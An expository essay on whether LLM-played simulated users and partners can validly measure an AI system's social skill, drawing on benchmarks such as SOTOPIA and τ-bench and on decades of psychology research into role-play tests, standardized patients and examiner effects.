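# Whether simulated interlocutors can validly measure an AI system's social skill

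## What is a simulated interlocutor, and when would a test that uses one be valid?

A simulated interlocutor is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) instructed to play the other person in a conversation. Evaluators use simulated interlocutors to test AI systems that deal with people. For example, they might give the model a customer's name, complaint and temper instead of recruiting a real customer, let it exchange messages with the system under test, and score what happened. Zhou, Sun and colleagues noted in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) that the practice now extends to tests of customer service, software engineering, clinical diagnosis and social interaction. An airline or a hospital cares about the scores only to the extent that they hold for real passengers or patients.

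A test that uses a simulated interlocutor has four parts. The *test-taker* is the AI system whose social skill the evaluator wants to measure. The *simulated interlocutor*, or *simulator*, plays the other person. When that person is seeking help from the test-taker, the simulator is usually called a *simulated user*. The *scenario* describes the situation and gives each side private goals. The *judge*, which may be a person, a model or a fixed rule, scores the finished conversation. One model can be both simulator and judge, and *examiner* refers to whoever fills either role or both.

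The private goals matter because a test-taker that could read the other side's instructions would not need to ask, listen or guess, and the conversation would lose most of its social difficulty.

### An episode of SOTOPIA

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *SOTOPIA*, built an environment in which two characters meet and each pursues a goal. They had GPT-4 generate 90 scenarios and 40 characters with ages, occupations, personalities, values and secrets, and they checked the output by hand. They assigned five pairs of characters to each scenario, for a total of 450 tasks. What characters know about each other depends on their relationship. Strangers see nothing of each other's profile, acquaintances see the name, occupation, pronouns and public information, and friends, relatives and romantic partners see everything except the secrets.

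In one SOTOPIA scenario, Zane Bennett, a 38-year-old graphic designer, is selling a new Samsung phone listed at $650. His target price is $610. Giselle Rousseau, a 21-year-old art student, wants to buy it, and her target is $454. Each earns a bonus for beating their target and a penalty for missing it badly, and neither can see the other's target. A person or a model can play either role. In the example that Zhou and colleagues print, a person plays Giselle and GPT-4 plays Zane. Zane asks for the full price, and Giselle objects that a private sale comes without a dealer's warranty. Zane comes down to $620 but reveals that this is slightly above his target. Giselle then offers $400, citing doubts about where the phones came from.

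Giselle's and Zane's target prices are $156 apart, so no price can satisfy both of them. How well Giselle does therefore depends partly on how hard Zane bargains. In many conversations without haggling, one person's success also depends partly on how the other behaves, though this is less obvious.

The characters take turns, and on each turn a character can speak, gesture, perform a physical action (in text), do nothing, or leave. The episode ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns, a limit Zhou and colleagues chose because people normally finish most of the tasks within it. The judge then scores each character on seven dimensions.

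| Dimension | Range | What the judge rates |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | How natural the behaviour was, and how well it fitted the character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | How much new and important information the character gained |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the character gave away what it wanted to hide |
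| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the tie between the two, or the character's reputation, got better or worse |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether the character broke social norms or the law |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What the character gained or lost in money, goods or prospects |

The seven scores have different ranges. Zhou and colleagues treat keeping a secret and obeying the law as a baseline, so a character earns no points for doing either but can lose ten for failing. A buyer who bullied Zane down to $400 could score highly on the goal but lose points for the relationship. Human raters and GPT-4 both judged the characters, using the same instructions, and had to give reasons for each score. Zhou and colleagues average the seven scores to get an overall figure, so a flawless performance comes to about 5.7 rather than 10.

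### A task from τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has a narrower subject and is scored much more strictly. It contains 115 customer-service tasks for an invented online shop and 50 for an invented airline. The test-taker is an agent, a model that can use software tools as well as talk. The agent gets a written policy to follow and tools for looking up or changing information in the company's database. GPT-4 plays the simulated customer and sees only its own instruction and the conversation so far.

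In one retail task, the simulator plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She should mention both requests together. If she can have only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The instruction describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

The agent knows none of this at the start. Under the policy, it must first identify Mei by her email address or by her name and postcode. Before making any change, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. It can process a return or an exchange on a delivered order, but not both. It should tell Mei that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, then process the return of the bottle and refund her credit card.

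The judge is a rule with two checks. The first compares the database at the end of the conversation with the single correct final state, and the second searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. Each check yields 1 or 0, and the score is their product. The agent may use any wording and look up anything. This works only if exactly one outcome is correct, which is why Mei's preferences are unusually specific. Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and rewrote each instruction until they saw no ambiguity.

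This kind of rule is quick to apply and leaves no room for dispute, but it misses some failures. An agent that returned the bottle before Mei confirmed would break the policy and could still score 1, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that was brusque with a sad customer would also lose no points, unless the simulated Mei took offence and changed her request.

*MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor to τ-bench with 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, so the agent has to talk the customer through steps that only the customer can carry out. *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese counterpart, cautions that even after revisions, τ-bench contains some tasks that no agent can solve or that lack a single fixed answer.

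### Why evaluators simulate the other person

An obvious reason to use simulated interlocutors is that they cost less than people. At 2024 prices, the simulated customer in a τ-bench retail task cost $0.23, compared with $0.38 for the agent, so simulating customers for all 115 retail tasks cost about $26. The people who rated SOTOPIA episodes earned $12.40 an hour and took 10 to 15 minutes per episode, so it cost two or three dollars just to have one person judge an existing conversation. Simulators also save time. A developer can run hundreds of conversations in parallel overnight without recruiting or briefing anyone, then run them again after the next change to the system.

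A simulated interlocutor also makes a test repeatable. An evaluator can present the same Mei Davis to ten systems, or to one system ten times, with no fatigue or memory carried over from earlier attempts. Her wording still varies from run to run, because the model picks its words partly at random. Yao and colleagues use such repeated runs to measure how consistent an agent is, which matters to a company with millions of callers. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in 6 runs out of 8, its ordinary success rate is 0.75. The 8 runs contain 28 possible pairs, and both runs succeeded in 15 of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or about 0.54.

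The safety argument for simulation applies when the other person is vulnerable. In *Social Skill Training with Large Language Models*, Yang, Ziems and colleagues (2024) argue that a novice therapist can practise on a simulated patient without putting anyone at risk. The same argument applies to testing machines, since no one should use a real suicidal caller to find out how a chatbot responds. But Yang and colleagues add that therapy calls for a "standardized partner", like the actors who present the same patient to every medical student, and that most simulations built on language models are not consistent enough to meet that standard. The case for simulation is therefore strongest in the roles where a poor simulator would mislead most.

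### Social skill, reliability and validity

As a working definition, *social skill* is the ability to pursue a goal through conversation while working out what the other person wants, knows and feels, and without needlessly damaging the relationship or violating the norms of the situation. It includes several abilities. Yang and colleagues list active listening, conflict avoidance, conflict resolution, empathy and rhetoric, and a system could be good at one and poor at another. The definition concerns conduct, because a system might answer written questions about a quarrel perfectly and still handle a quarrel badly. It does not require the system to feel anything.

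Without an explicit definition of social skill, when two tests of it disagree, nobody can say whether one of them is wrong or whether they measure different things. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels of measurement. The first is the background concept, which here is social skill in its vague, everyday sense. The second is the systematized concept, an explicit definition such as the one above. The third is the instrument, for example SOTOPIA with its characters and its judge, and the fourth is the individual measurement, such as a 7 for Giselle's goal in one episode. Wallach and colleagues complain that people in machine learning tend to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument.

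A test is *reliable* if its scores stay much the same when an evaluator reruns the episodes a week later or gives the transcripts to a second judge. (Yao and colleagues use "reliability" to mean the consistency of the agent, but a reliable test can be given to an erratic agent.) Reliability is necessary for validity but not nearly sufficient, because a simulator that gives way at the first polite request will produce very stable scores without testing much social skill.

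*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly. The evidence for construct validity therefore has to be indirect. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds. A test has content validity if it covers all the important aspects of the quality. It has convergent validity if its scores rise and fall with those of other tests of the same quality, and discriminant validity if they do not rise and fall with those of tests of something else. If the "social skill" scores of a dozen systems followed their arithmetic scores almost exactly, we would suspect that the test was not measuring social skill.

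*Predictive validity* here is the degree to which scores with simulators match or predict scores with people. Simulated scores can rank systems correctly even when they don't match the scores with people. Suppose three systems score 9, 8 and 7 with simulators and 6, 5 and 4 with people. *Rank agreement* is perfect because the order is the same, but *calibration*, the agreement in level, is off by three points. A company could rely on the simulators to choose the best of the three, but a regulator who requires at least a 7 with people would wrongly approve all three by looking only at the simulated scores.

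### The quantity to estimate

Scores with *which* people, though? Bean and colleagues point out that the items in a benchmark are in effect a sample from a much larger set of items that its makers could have used. The same holds for conversation partners, and Zhou and colleagues accordingly count the other player's way of behaving as part of SOTOPIA's space of tasks. The natural quantity to estimate is then the test-taker's expected score over a stated *target population* of partners and scenarios:

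θ = Σ p(i, s) × m(i, s)

Here p(i, s) is the share of conversations in the target population that pair a partner of type *i* with scenario *s*, and m(i, s) is the mean score the test-taker would earn over many such conversations. The sum runs over all combinations of *i* and *s*.

In a hypothetical example, a system scores 8 out of 10 with cooperative customers and 4 with hostile ones. If 80% of customers are cooperative, its expected score is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2. If only half are, it is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.0. The system is the same in both cases and neither figure is a truer measure of its social skill, so that skill has no single value until someone specifies the population of customers.

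There isn't always a fact about which of two systems is better, because the answer can depend on the mix of customers. Suppose a rival system scores 7 with cooperative customers and 6 with hostile ones. It averages 6.8 and loses to the first system if 80% of customers are cooperative, but averages 6.5 and wins if only half are. The two systems tie when two thirds are cooperative. A bookshop and a debt collector could therefore be right to choose different systems based on the same scores.

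The average is only one of the quantities a test could estimate. Someone who runs a crisis line may care more about the share of conversations that go very badly. Like the average, that share depends on the population.

A test that uses simulators would be valid for this purpose if it met three conditions. The mix of simulated partners and scenarios has to match the mix in the target population. For each type, the test-taker has to earn the same average score with the simulator as it would with a person. And the judge has to score what the evaluator means by social skill. Suppose an evaluator gets the mix right, half and half, but the simulated hostile customers relent so quickly that the first system scores 6 with them instead of 4. The estimate is then 7.0 when the true score is 6.0, and running more conversations would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

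A test can be valid even if its simulator is stilted and would not pass for human, as long as the test-taker gets the same scores as it would with a person. A fluent, charming simulator that never loses its temper would not meet this standard. This is a real risk, since Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that simulated customers were more cooperative than people.

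## What happened when people were tested with actors and examiners?

Psychologists used staged partners to study social behavior decades before a language model could play one. They wanted to know how a shy man behaves on a date, or how a hospital patient turns down an unfair request, but they could not follow people around until such a moment arrived. So they acted out the situation in a laboratory, with an assistant, called a *confederate*, in the other role. Medical schools and language examiners adopted similar methods for their own reasons. All of them had to ask whether the scores reflected how people behaved outside the test, and some of them checked.

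### Role-play tests of social skill

In a typical role-play test of the 1970s, an experimenter describes a scene over an intercom, a confederate speaks one line, and the test-taker replies as if the scene were real. Raters watch the videotape and score qualities such as eye contact, loudness, length of reply and overall effectiveness. Many of these tests stop after the single reply, so they sample much less conversation than a 20-turn SOTOPIA episode.

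Bellack, Hersen and Turner challenged the method in *Role-play tests for assessing social skills: Are they valid?* (1978). Jackson (1982) describes their two experiments in *Measuring Social Anxiety Utilizing Role-Play*. In the first, ten mental health experts judged the role-played replies of five psychiatric patients. Their judgments agreed well with the research assistants' ratings of assertiveness, at least in scenes that called for negative assertion, such as a refusal, so the scoring was sensible. In the second, the researchers observed ten male and ten female psychiatric patients in a role-play test, two interviews and two sessions of a treatment group. The patients' behaviour in the role play did not correlate significantly with the same behaviour in the interviews or the groups, although the interviews and the groups correlated with each other on two measures.

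This is weaker evidence against role play than it looks. With 20 people, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant by the usual standard, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. In the same volume of the journal, Curran (1978) objected in *Comments on Bellack, Hersen, and Turner's paper* that the sample was unsatisfactory, the account of the judges' training was inadequate, some of the rated qualities were poorly described, and the observations came from different media. He also doubted that the situations were the right ones, which is probably the most damaging objection. The role play called for assertion, while the interviewer asked open-ended questions. Someone who can't refuse an unfair request may still talk fluently about themselves, so a role play can be a good test of assertion without predicting how people do in an interview. Bellack and his co-workers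 had seen this difficulty, but they replied that the interviews and the groups also differed in content and still agreed in part. They suspected the role-play format, and thought that chronic patients might find it especially hard to act as if a scene were real.

Bellack, Hersen and Lamparski tried to fix these faults in a second study in 1979, which Jackson also describes. They recruited 39 men and 39 women whose dating experience ranged from little to a lot, and took the 20 scenes from existing inventories of skill with the opposite sex. An assistant of the opposite sex sat across from the test-taker and delivered the prompts. At a second session, an experimenter announced a delay and showed in another person, who seemed to be waiting too. The researchers secretly videotaped what followed.

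For women, the two settings agreed moderately. Length of reply, questions, speech disruptions and overall effectiveness in the role play each correlated with three or four of the five behaviours raters scored in the waiting room. For men, almost the only link was between length of reply and the number of open-ended questions. Even where the two settings agreed, the role play mostly accounted for less than 25% of the variance in waiting-room behaviour, which corresponds to a correlation below 0.5.

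The other person in the waiting room was also a confederate, a woman for male test-takers and a man for female ones, who had been told to respond suitably to whatever the test-taker said but to say little. The "natural" situation was therefore also a simulation, and differed from the role play mainly in that the test-taker didn't know it. A real stranger might have talked without pause or opened a magazine. Nobody can tell from this study whether the role play would have predicted behaviour with real strangers better or worse. An evaluator who validates one simulated interlocutor against a second, more lifelike one also can't tell from that comparison how well the first predicts behaviour with real people.

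### What counts as real life?

Van Hasselt, Hersen and Bellack (1981), in *The Validity of Role Play Tests for Assessing Social Skills in Children*, compared role-play scores with measures that did not involve confederates. They gave role-play scenes to 22 boys and 20 girls aged 8 to 10, observed the children in natural settings, and collected ratings from classmates and teachers. The correlations were generally quite low, and the role-play scores changed too much when the children took the test again.

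Unstable scores limit every other correlation. In classical test theory the correlation that a researcher observes is

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the standard)

where each reliability runs from 0 to 1. If a role-play test had a reliability of 0.4, for example, it could not correlate above 0.63 even with a perfect record of the child's real social life. Part of the failure with children may therefore come from noise, which more scenes would reduce.

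More scenes would not settle which standard to use, though. The classmates' and teachers' ratings agreed with each other in several respects, but neither was closely related to how friendly the children seemed to observers, in the role play or outside it. A test could therefore predict popularity well and observed friendliness badly, or the reverse, so someone has to decide which of them the test is for.

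Burkhart, Green and Harrison ran into the same problem in 1979 when they tested students' assertiveness. About two weeks after a role-play test, a confederate phoned each student, pretended to be taking the same psychology course and asked for help preparing for an exam. According to Jackson, assertiveness in the role play did not correlate significantly with assertiveness on the phone. The researchers attributed this to the phone call, which they thought was too narrow to represent assertiveness in general. They may have been right, but then a strong correlation with the same call would also have been weak evidence that the role play was valid.

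### Test-takers at their best

People behave differently in role play than in ordinary life partly because they know they are acting. Higgins, Alonso and Pendleton isolated this effect in 1979. Jackson reports that they had a female experimenter tell 52 students, one at a time, that they would get no research credit because a second participant had failed to turn up. She then made up to six requests to reschedule, starting with the most unreasonable, until the student agreed or had refused all six. In the role-play half of the design, students knew beforehand that what she said would not be real and had to respond as if it were. The other students believed her. The role-playing students refused more readily than those who believed her, and raters judged them more assertive.

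Both groups met the same experimenter with the same requests, so a better performance from her would not have closed the gap. The groups differed because a student who believes that credit and someone's goodwill are at stake has reasons to yield that an actor lacks. This mechanism depends on human motives and may not apply to a language model, which has no research credit to lose. An evaluator can still use the same design with a model, by keeping the partner's words the same and varying only what the model believes about the partner.

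Wessberg, Mariotto and colleagues found a different pattern in the same year, again by Jackson's account. They had 45 male students hold two role-played conversations with women and, after each one, wait with a confederate during a supposed delay. Judges rated the men as more skilful in the role plays than in the waiting periods but ranked them in much the same order in both, so rank agreement was good and calibration was poor. The men said the waiting periods were more like real life. A clinic could have used these role plays to find the men who most needed help, but would have overestimated how well they managed in daily life.

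Instructions can also change the level of skill people show. Westefeld, Galassi and Galassi told some of 80 unassertive students to act effectively and others to act normally, and those told to act effectively behaved more assertively. *Effects of situational demand in the role-play assessment of assertive behavior* also found more assertion when the demand for it was high, and concluded that role plays tend to measure maximal rather than typical performance. *Analogue observational methods in the assessment of social functioning in adults*, a review written for clinicians, identifies instructions as a special concern.

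Maximal and typical performance are both worth knowing. Curran (1979), in *Pandora's box reopened?*, defined social skills as capabilities that an observer infers from performance, and warned that thoughts and emotions also affect performance. By this definition, a man who is charming in a role play but silent at parties has the skill, but something else, perhaps fear, keeps him from using it. A therapist would treat him differently from a man who could not manage the role play either. For a company that wants to know how its callers will fare, typical performance matters more. The distinction also applies to AI systems, because any test that announces which quality it measures may measure what the test-taker can do when prompted rather than what it usually does, and an AI system's instructions can contain such an announcement.

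### Better results in schizophrenia

Role-play tests stayed in use longest in research on schizophrenia, where difficulty dealing with people is a central symptom. The tests also improved there, partly because researchers replaced the single reply with a short conversation.

In *Relations between social skills and ward behavior in chronic schizophrenia*, Penn, Mueser and colleagues (1995) studied 28 inpatients whose current stay had averaged more than nine years. Each patient had two three-minute conversations, one with a man and one with a woman, each playing a new volunteer on the ward. If the patient fell silent for five seconds, the conversation partner used a standard prompt, such as a question about hobbies. Two raters who did not know the patients scored overall social skill and eight components of it. Ward staff separately rated the patients' behaviour over the past month in four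 areas.

Of the 36 correlations between behavior in the role play and on the ward, 8 were significant, all in the expected direction. Chance alone would produce about 2 significant correlations. The largest, between clear speech and activity on the ward, had a magnitude of 0.43. But 6 of the 8 involved clarity or fluency of speech, which are hardly central to social skill. Overall skill in the role play correlated at only 0.14 with social mixing on the ward, the measure that should resemble it most.

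Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain this low figure. Penn and colleagues report inter-rater agreement of 0.78 for overall skill and 0.73 for social mixing. Putting these into the formula above gives a corrected correlation of 0.14 ÷ √(0.78 × 0.73), or about 0.19. This doesn't correct for any day-to-day variation in how a patient performs, but that variation would have to be very large to turn 0.19 into a strong relationship.

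Penn and colleagues offer another explanation. A hospital ward gives people few chances to show social skill, and other deficits may determine how very ill patients behave. Earlier studies of less severely ill patients had found much stronger links between role play and how people managed in the community. If this explanation is right, the same test, with the same confederates and raters, predicts behaviour well in one population and poorly in another. Anyone who calls a role-play test valid therefore needs to specify the population and what the test is meant to predict.

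Later work used the Maryland Assessment of Social Competence, in which a staff member plays someone from the community in several three-minute conversations, using scripted replies that leave the patient to keep the conversation going. *Social/Communication Skills, Cognition, and Vocational Functioning in Schizophrenia* (Dickinson, Bellack and Gold, 2006) compared 29 patients with good work histories and 26 with poor ones. The first group did markedly better in the role plays, with an odds ratio of 3.61, where 1 would mean no association. This is stronger evidence than a waiting-room encounter because no confederate staged the patients' work histories. However, years of work may teach people to converse, so the direction of cause remains unclear. Separating two contrasting groups is also easier than predicting how one person will do.

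Bellack had done much to cast doubt on role play, but by then he was defending it. In *Psychometric Characteristics of Role-Play Assessments of Social Skill in Schizophrenia*, Bellack, Brown and Thomas-Lohrman (2006) drew on five large studies and concluded that the Maryland test has good psychometric properties. They asked whether raters can score the scenes reliably, how many scenes a test needs and whether behaviour is stable over time. Good answers to these questions remove the defect that had spoiled the children's test, but they don't show how closely a patient's behaviour with the staff member matches his behaviour with a landlord.

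Role play has also been good at detecting the effects of training. Jackson describes a 1970 experiment by McFall and Marston in which students who rehearsed assertive behaviour improved more than a control group on 16 tape-recorded situations. Two weeks later, a confederate posing as a magazine salesman telephoned both groups, and the differences between them followed the same pattern. A test can detect the average effect of training even if it does little to predict which students will resist a salesman.

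### Who plays the patient, and who asks the questions?

When a medical school examines each student on a different real patient, some students get an easier examination than others. In the 1960s, the American neurologist Howard Barrows introduced an alternative, in which a healthy person learns to present the same history, symptoms and manner to each student. Medical educators now call this person a *standardized patient*. Standardized patients closely resemble simulated interlocutors, since both work from a written case and reveal some facts only when asked.

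Standardization removes much of the variation between patients, but scores still depend on which cases are used. In *Assessment of Clinical Skills with Standardized Patients*, van der Vleuten and Swanson (1990) reviewed large-scale examinations and concluded that the choice of cases was the main threat to reliability. Differences between actors who shared a role mattered less. A student who does well with chest pain may do badly with a headache, so an examination needs many cases to produce reliable scores. This sampling problem applies to any test-taker whose performance varies from one scenario to another.

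Examiners also add variation to the marks. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency*, analysed the clinical examination that British doctors take to become members of the Royal Colleges of Physicians. They attributed 87% of the systematic variance in marks to differences between candidates, 12% to differences between examiners and 1% to differences between the examination's stations. These percentages exclude random error, so the examiners' share of the total variance was below 12%. Even this small share can decide the result for a candidate near the pass mark.

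A scoring rule can be applied consistently and still reward the wrong thing. In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) tested medical students, trainee doctors and experienced family doctors with standardized patients. (An OSCE is a clinical examination made up of short stations.) The experienced doctors got the best overall ratings from examiners but did worse on the checklists, which gave credit for each question asked. An expert who recognizes the problem early asks fewer questions. In Jackson's own experiment with 55 students, one set of raters counted signs of anxiety on videotape and another judged anxiety as a whole, and the two sets of scores were unrelated. The raters who counted signs agreed with each other well (0.88) and the others only moderately (0.49), but the higher agreement does not establish that the signs they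 counted were signs of anxiety.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *A comparison of data produced by different behavioral assessment techniques*, Nelson, Hayes and colleagues assessed 50 undergraduates on starting, maintaining and ending relationships, using role plays, interviews, questionnaires and self-ratings. The students rated their own social skill lower than the experimenters did.

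An interviewer affects how a candidate performs. Annie Brown's *Interviewer variation and the co-construction of speaking proficiency* (2003) compared two interviews with the same candidate in an English speaking test. One interviewer asked explicit questions, followed up the answers and showed interest, and the candidate spoke at length. The other asked more closed questions and left it unclear when he wanted her to continue, and she said less. Raters who heard the recordings thought her a more willing and effective communicator with the first interviewer, though her English can hardly have changed between the two interviews.

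Brown closely analysed one candidate's interviews with two interviewers, whom she chose because they differed. Her analysis explains how an interviewer can raise or lower a score, but not how often this happens or by how much on average. Older role-play research suggests that the partner's effect depends on the skill being tested. In work by Eisler, Hersen and colleagues in 1975, which Jackson summarizes, 60 male patients were more assertive towards women than towards men in scenes of conflict, and also offered women more praise. Penn and colleagues, by contrast, found that the confederate's sex made no significant difference to any skill.

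If an examination board randomly assigns candidates to many interviewers, a harsh interviewer's candidates will do worse on average, and a statistician can estimate the harshness and correct for it. But when a single simulator talks to every AI system in a test, any leniency raises all the scores together and can't be detected from the scores alone. Even the ranking is reliable only if the simulator's habits suit every system equally. Closed questions, for instance, may lower a talkative system's score more than a terse one's.

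### When the test-taker reads the examiner

Some test-takers also introduce error by working out what the examiner wants and answering that. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget tested whether children understand that moving objects doesn't change how many there are. An adult lays out two equal rows of counters, asks whether they hold the same number, spreads one row out and asks again. Many children under about seven then answer that the longer row has more, and Piaget concluded that they had not yet grasped the conservation of number.

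In *Conservation accidents*, McGarrigle and Donaldson (1974) kept the counters and the questions but changed who moved the row. They tested 80 children between four and six. In one condition, the adult moved the counters deliberately. In the other, a "naughty" teddy bear escaped from its box and disturbed them, as if by accident. Most of the children answered correctly after the bear moved the counters, and most answered incorrectly after the adult did.

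They argue that children interpret what the adult does as well as what the adult says. When an adult changes something on purpose and then repeats a question, children presumably take the question to be about the change, so a child who answers "that one" may be talking about length. Repetition alone may also suggest to the child that the first answer was wrong. Rose and Blank found in the same year that six-year-olds made fewer mistakes if the adult asked only once, after the change.

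The main criticism is that the bear may mislead children in the opposite direction. If an accident suggests that nothing important has happened, a child can answer "the same" without understanding conservation. Moore and Frye (1986), in *The effect of experimenter's intention on the child's understanding of conservation*, tested this with changes that altered the number. The accidental version helped children when the right answer was "the same" and hurt them when it was not. So the bear replaced one hint with another rather than simply uncovering a competence that the adult had hidden. A better control varies the correct answer as well as the examiner's apparent purpose, so that a child who follows the hint will sometimes be wrong.

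Adults take hints too, and often want to help. Martin Orne (1962), in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*, described trying to find a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave participants a stack of 2,000 sheets of random numbers, each requiring 224 additions, and told them to keep working until he came back. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, while participants were still working. In a later version, participants had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces, and they still continued for hours. When Orne asked them why, they tended to say the task had some purpose, such as testing endurance.

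Orne concluded that a participant treats an experiment as a problem to solve and tries to work out what the experimenter hopes to find. He called the cues that convey the hypothesis *demand characteristics*, and included rumours, the laboratory, the instructions and the procedure among them. One of his checks was to describe the procedure to people who had not gone through it and ask how they would have behaved. If their guesses match how the real participants behaved, the cues alone could have produced the result.

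Critics have accepted that experiments contain cues to the hypothesis more readily than that participants use them to please the scientist. Milton Rosenberg argued in 1965 that participants worry about how the psychologist will judge them, and someone who wants to look healthy may act against the hypothesis. Other participants guess the hypothesis wrongly or don't care about it. An explanation based on cues is also hard to refute if a sceptic can invoke it after any unwelcome result without saying which cue was responsible. Although the wish to please or impress a scientist is part of human psychology, the cues are part of the test and are available to any test-taker able to use them, including an AI system that infers who its examiner is.

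Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who, in the early 1900s, answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, sincerely believed that he could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer and nearly always wrong when the questioner did not. Hans also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst traced the cue to the questioner's posture. People unknowingly leaned forward slightly after asking and straightened up when the taps reached the right number.

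The Clever Hans case has become a stock objection to surprising results, sometimes with little justification. Pfungst showed only how this horse succeeded, so anyone who alleges a similar effect elsewhere needs to identify the cue and run a test that removes it. Pfungst did this by using a questioner who did not know the answer. Designers of simulated conversations can't always do the same, because a simulator has to know its character's goals to pursue them. In the SOTOPIA sale, GPT-4 as Zane told the buyer that $620 was slightly above his target, so she learned something about his private price without having to work it out.

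## Does a social-skill score measure social skill?

A test can leave out part of the construct it is meant to measure, which psychometricians call *construct underrepresentation*, or reward something else, which they call *construct-irrelevant variance*. The scoring rule of τ-bench underrepresents social skill because it doesn't penalize an agent for being curt with a sad customer. A judge that gave extra points for long, courteous replies would add irrelevant variance, because a system can write such replies and still not notice that the customer wants to hang up.

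Fluency, politeness, length and staying in character are the factors most likely to distort a social-skill score. They are hard to remove because each is also, up to a point, part of social skill. Politeness usually helps, for example, but *SocialEval* (2025), a benchmark built on hand-written branching stories, found that models preferred positive social behaviour even when it made them fail at their goal. A judge that rewards warmth would score such a model too high.

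Staying in character may inflate models' scores in the same way. For *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid trained annotators to compare the replies of 15 models across 5,702 invented social situations and explain their preferences. Annotators' comments about staying in character were fairly balanced between praise and complaint, but their comments about what the models did, or how well the models understood other people's minds, were mostly complaints. Wang and colleagues infer that benchmarks based on role play may systematically overestimate social skill. That is plausible for benchmarks that award separate points for staying in character, as SOTOPIA does.

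### What SOTOPIA's average rewards

SOTOPIA's overall score is the plain mean of seven scales. Zhou and colleagues published these averages in 2023 for four models, each of which played with all the others, with GPT-4 as the judge. The models are now obsolete, but the score is still calculated the same way.

| Dimension | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-70b | MPT-30b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believability | 9.28 | 9.15 | 8.10 | 6.17 |
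| Goal completion | 7.62 | 6.45 | 5.38 | 4.10 |
| Knowledge | 3.73 | 3.40 | 3.11 | 2.11 |
| Relationship | 1.94 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Social rules | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Secret | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Sum | 23.17 | 20.53 | 17.65 | 13.08 |

GPT-4's scores sum to 23.17, which gives an overall score of 3.31. Believability and goal completion account for 16.90 of those points, or about 73%, and believability alone accounts for 40%. So a large part of the apparent social-skill score is credit for sounding natural and staying in character.

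This share describes the level of the score, but evaluators mostly use scores to compare systems. GPT-4's total score is 2.64 points higher than GPT-3.5's. Believability accounts for 5% of that lead and goal completion for 44%. Against MPT-30b, a much weaker model that often lost track of its character, believability accounts for 31% of GPT-4's lead. The average therefore measures partly different things at different points in the range. Among weak models, it separates those that can hold a conversation together from those that can't, while strong models all get nearly the same believability score.

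The secret scale has the opposite problem. It spans ten points, but the four models differ on it by only 0.07, so it has almost no influence on their ranking. In a plain mean, a scale's influence on the ranking depends on how much the systems' scores vary, not on its range. MPT-30b, the worst model on five of the seven scales, has the best secret score, possibly because a character who barely responds to questions also reveals little.

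A leaked secret can matter a good deal in a single episode, but when the scales are averaged, gains on other scales can offset it. Suppose a seller reveals something damaging and loses three points on the secret scale, then closes a better deal that adds two points for the goal and one for financial benefit. The overall score is unchanged, and the good price has counted twice, as a goal and as money. Someone choosing a system to handle medical records would not accept any gain on other scales in exchange for a leak, and could set a minimum on the secret scale instead of averaging it in.

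Zhou and colleagues also had people play 20 tasks, both with GPT-4 and with each other. When people played with GPT-4, they scored 5.95 for goal completion and GPT-4 scored 4.85, a significant difference. Averaging all seven scales nearly hides this lead, giving 2.68 for the people and 2.59 for GPT-4. The people lost 0.60 points on social rules, which cancelled more than half of their lead on the goal, and GPT-4 scored slightly higher for believability. The researchers had picked these tasks because they were hard for GPT-4, so the people's lead may be smaller on other tasks.

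### Taking away the hidden information

An evaluator using SOTOPIA's scales could still fail to measure much of social skill if the characters know too much. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, tested this by running all 450 of SOTOPIA's tasks in three ways. In the first, two copies of a model each played one character and saw only that character's goal and secrets. In the "mindreaders" arrangement, each copy also saw the other character's goal and secrets. In the "script" arrangement, a single model saw everything and wrote the whole dialogue at once. They used GPT-3.5 and the openly available Mixtral-8x7B, and GPT-4 judged the results.

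| Average goal completion (0 to 10) | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, private information | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Two models, goals and secrets visible | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| One model writes both sides | 8.44 | 8.40 |

GPT-3.5 and Mixtral both scored lowest when each character's information was private. The order of the conditions stayed the same when Zhou, Su and colleagues removed everything about the characters except their names, so it does not depend on elaborate profiles. Seeing the other side's information accounted for 0.50 of GPT-3.5's total gain of 1.49 points and 0.81 of Mixtral's gain of 0.91. The rest came from having one model write both characters.

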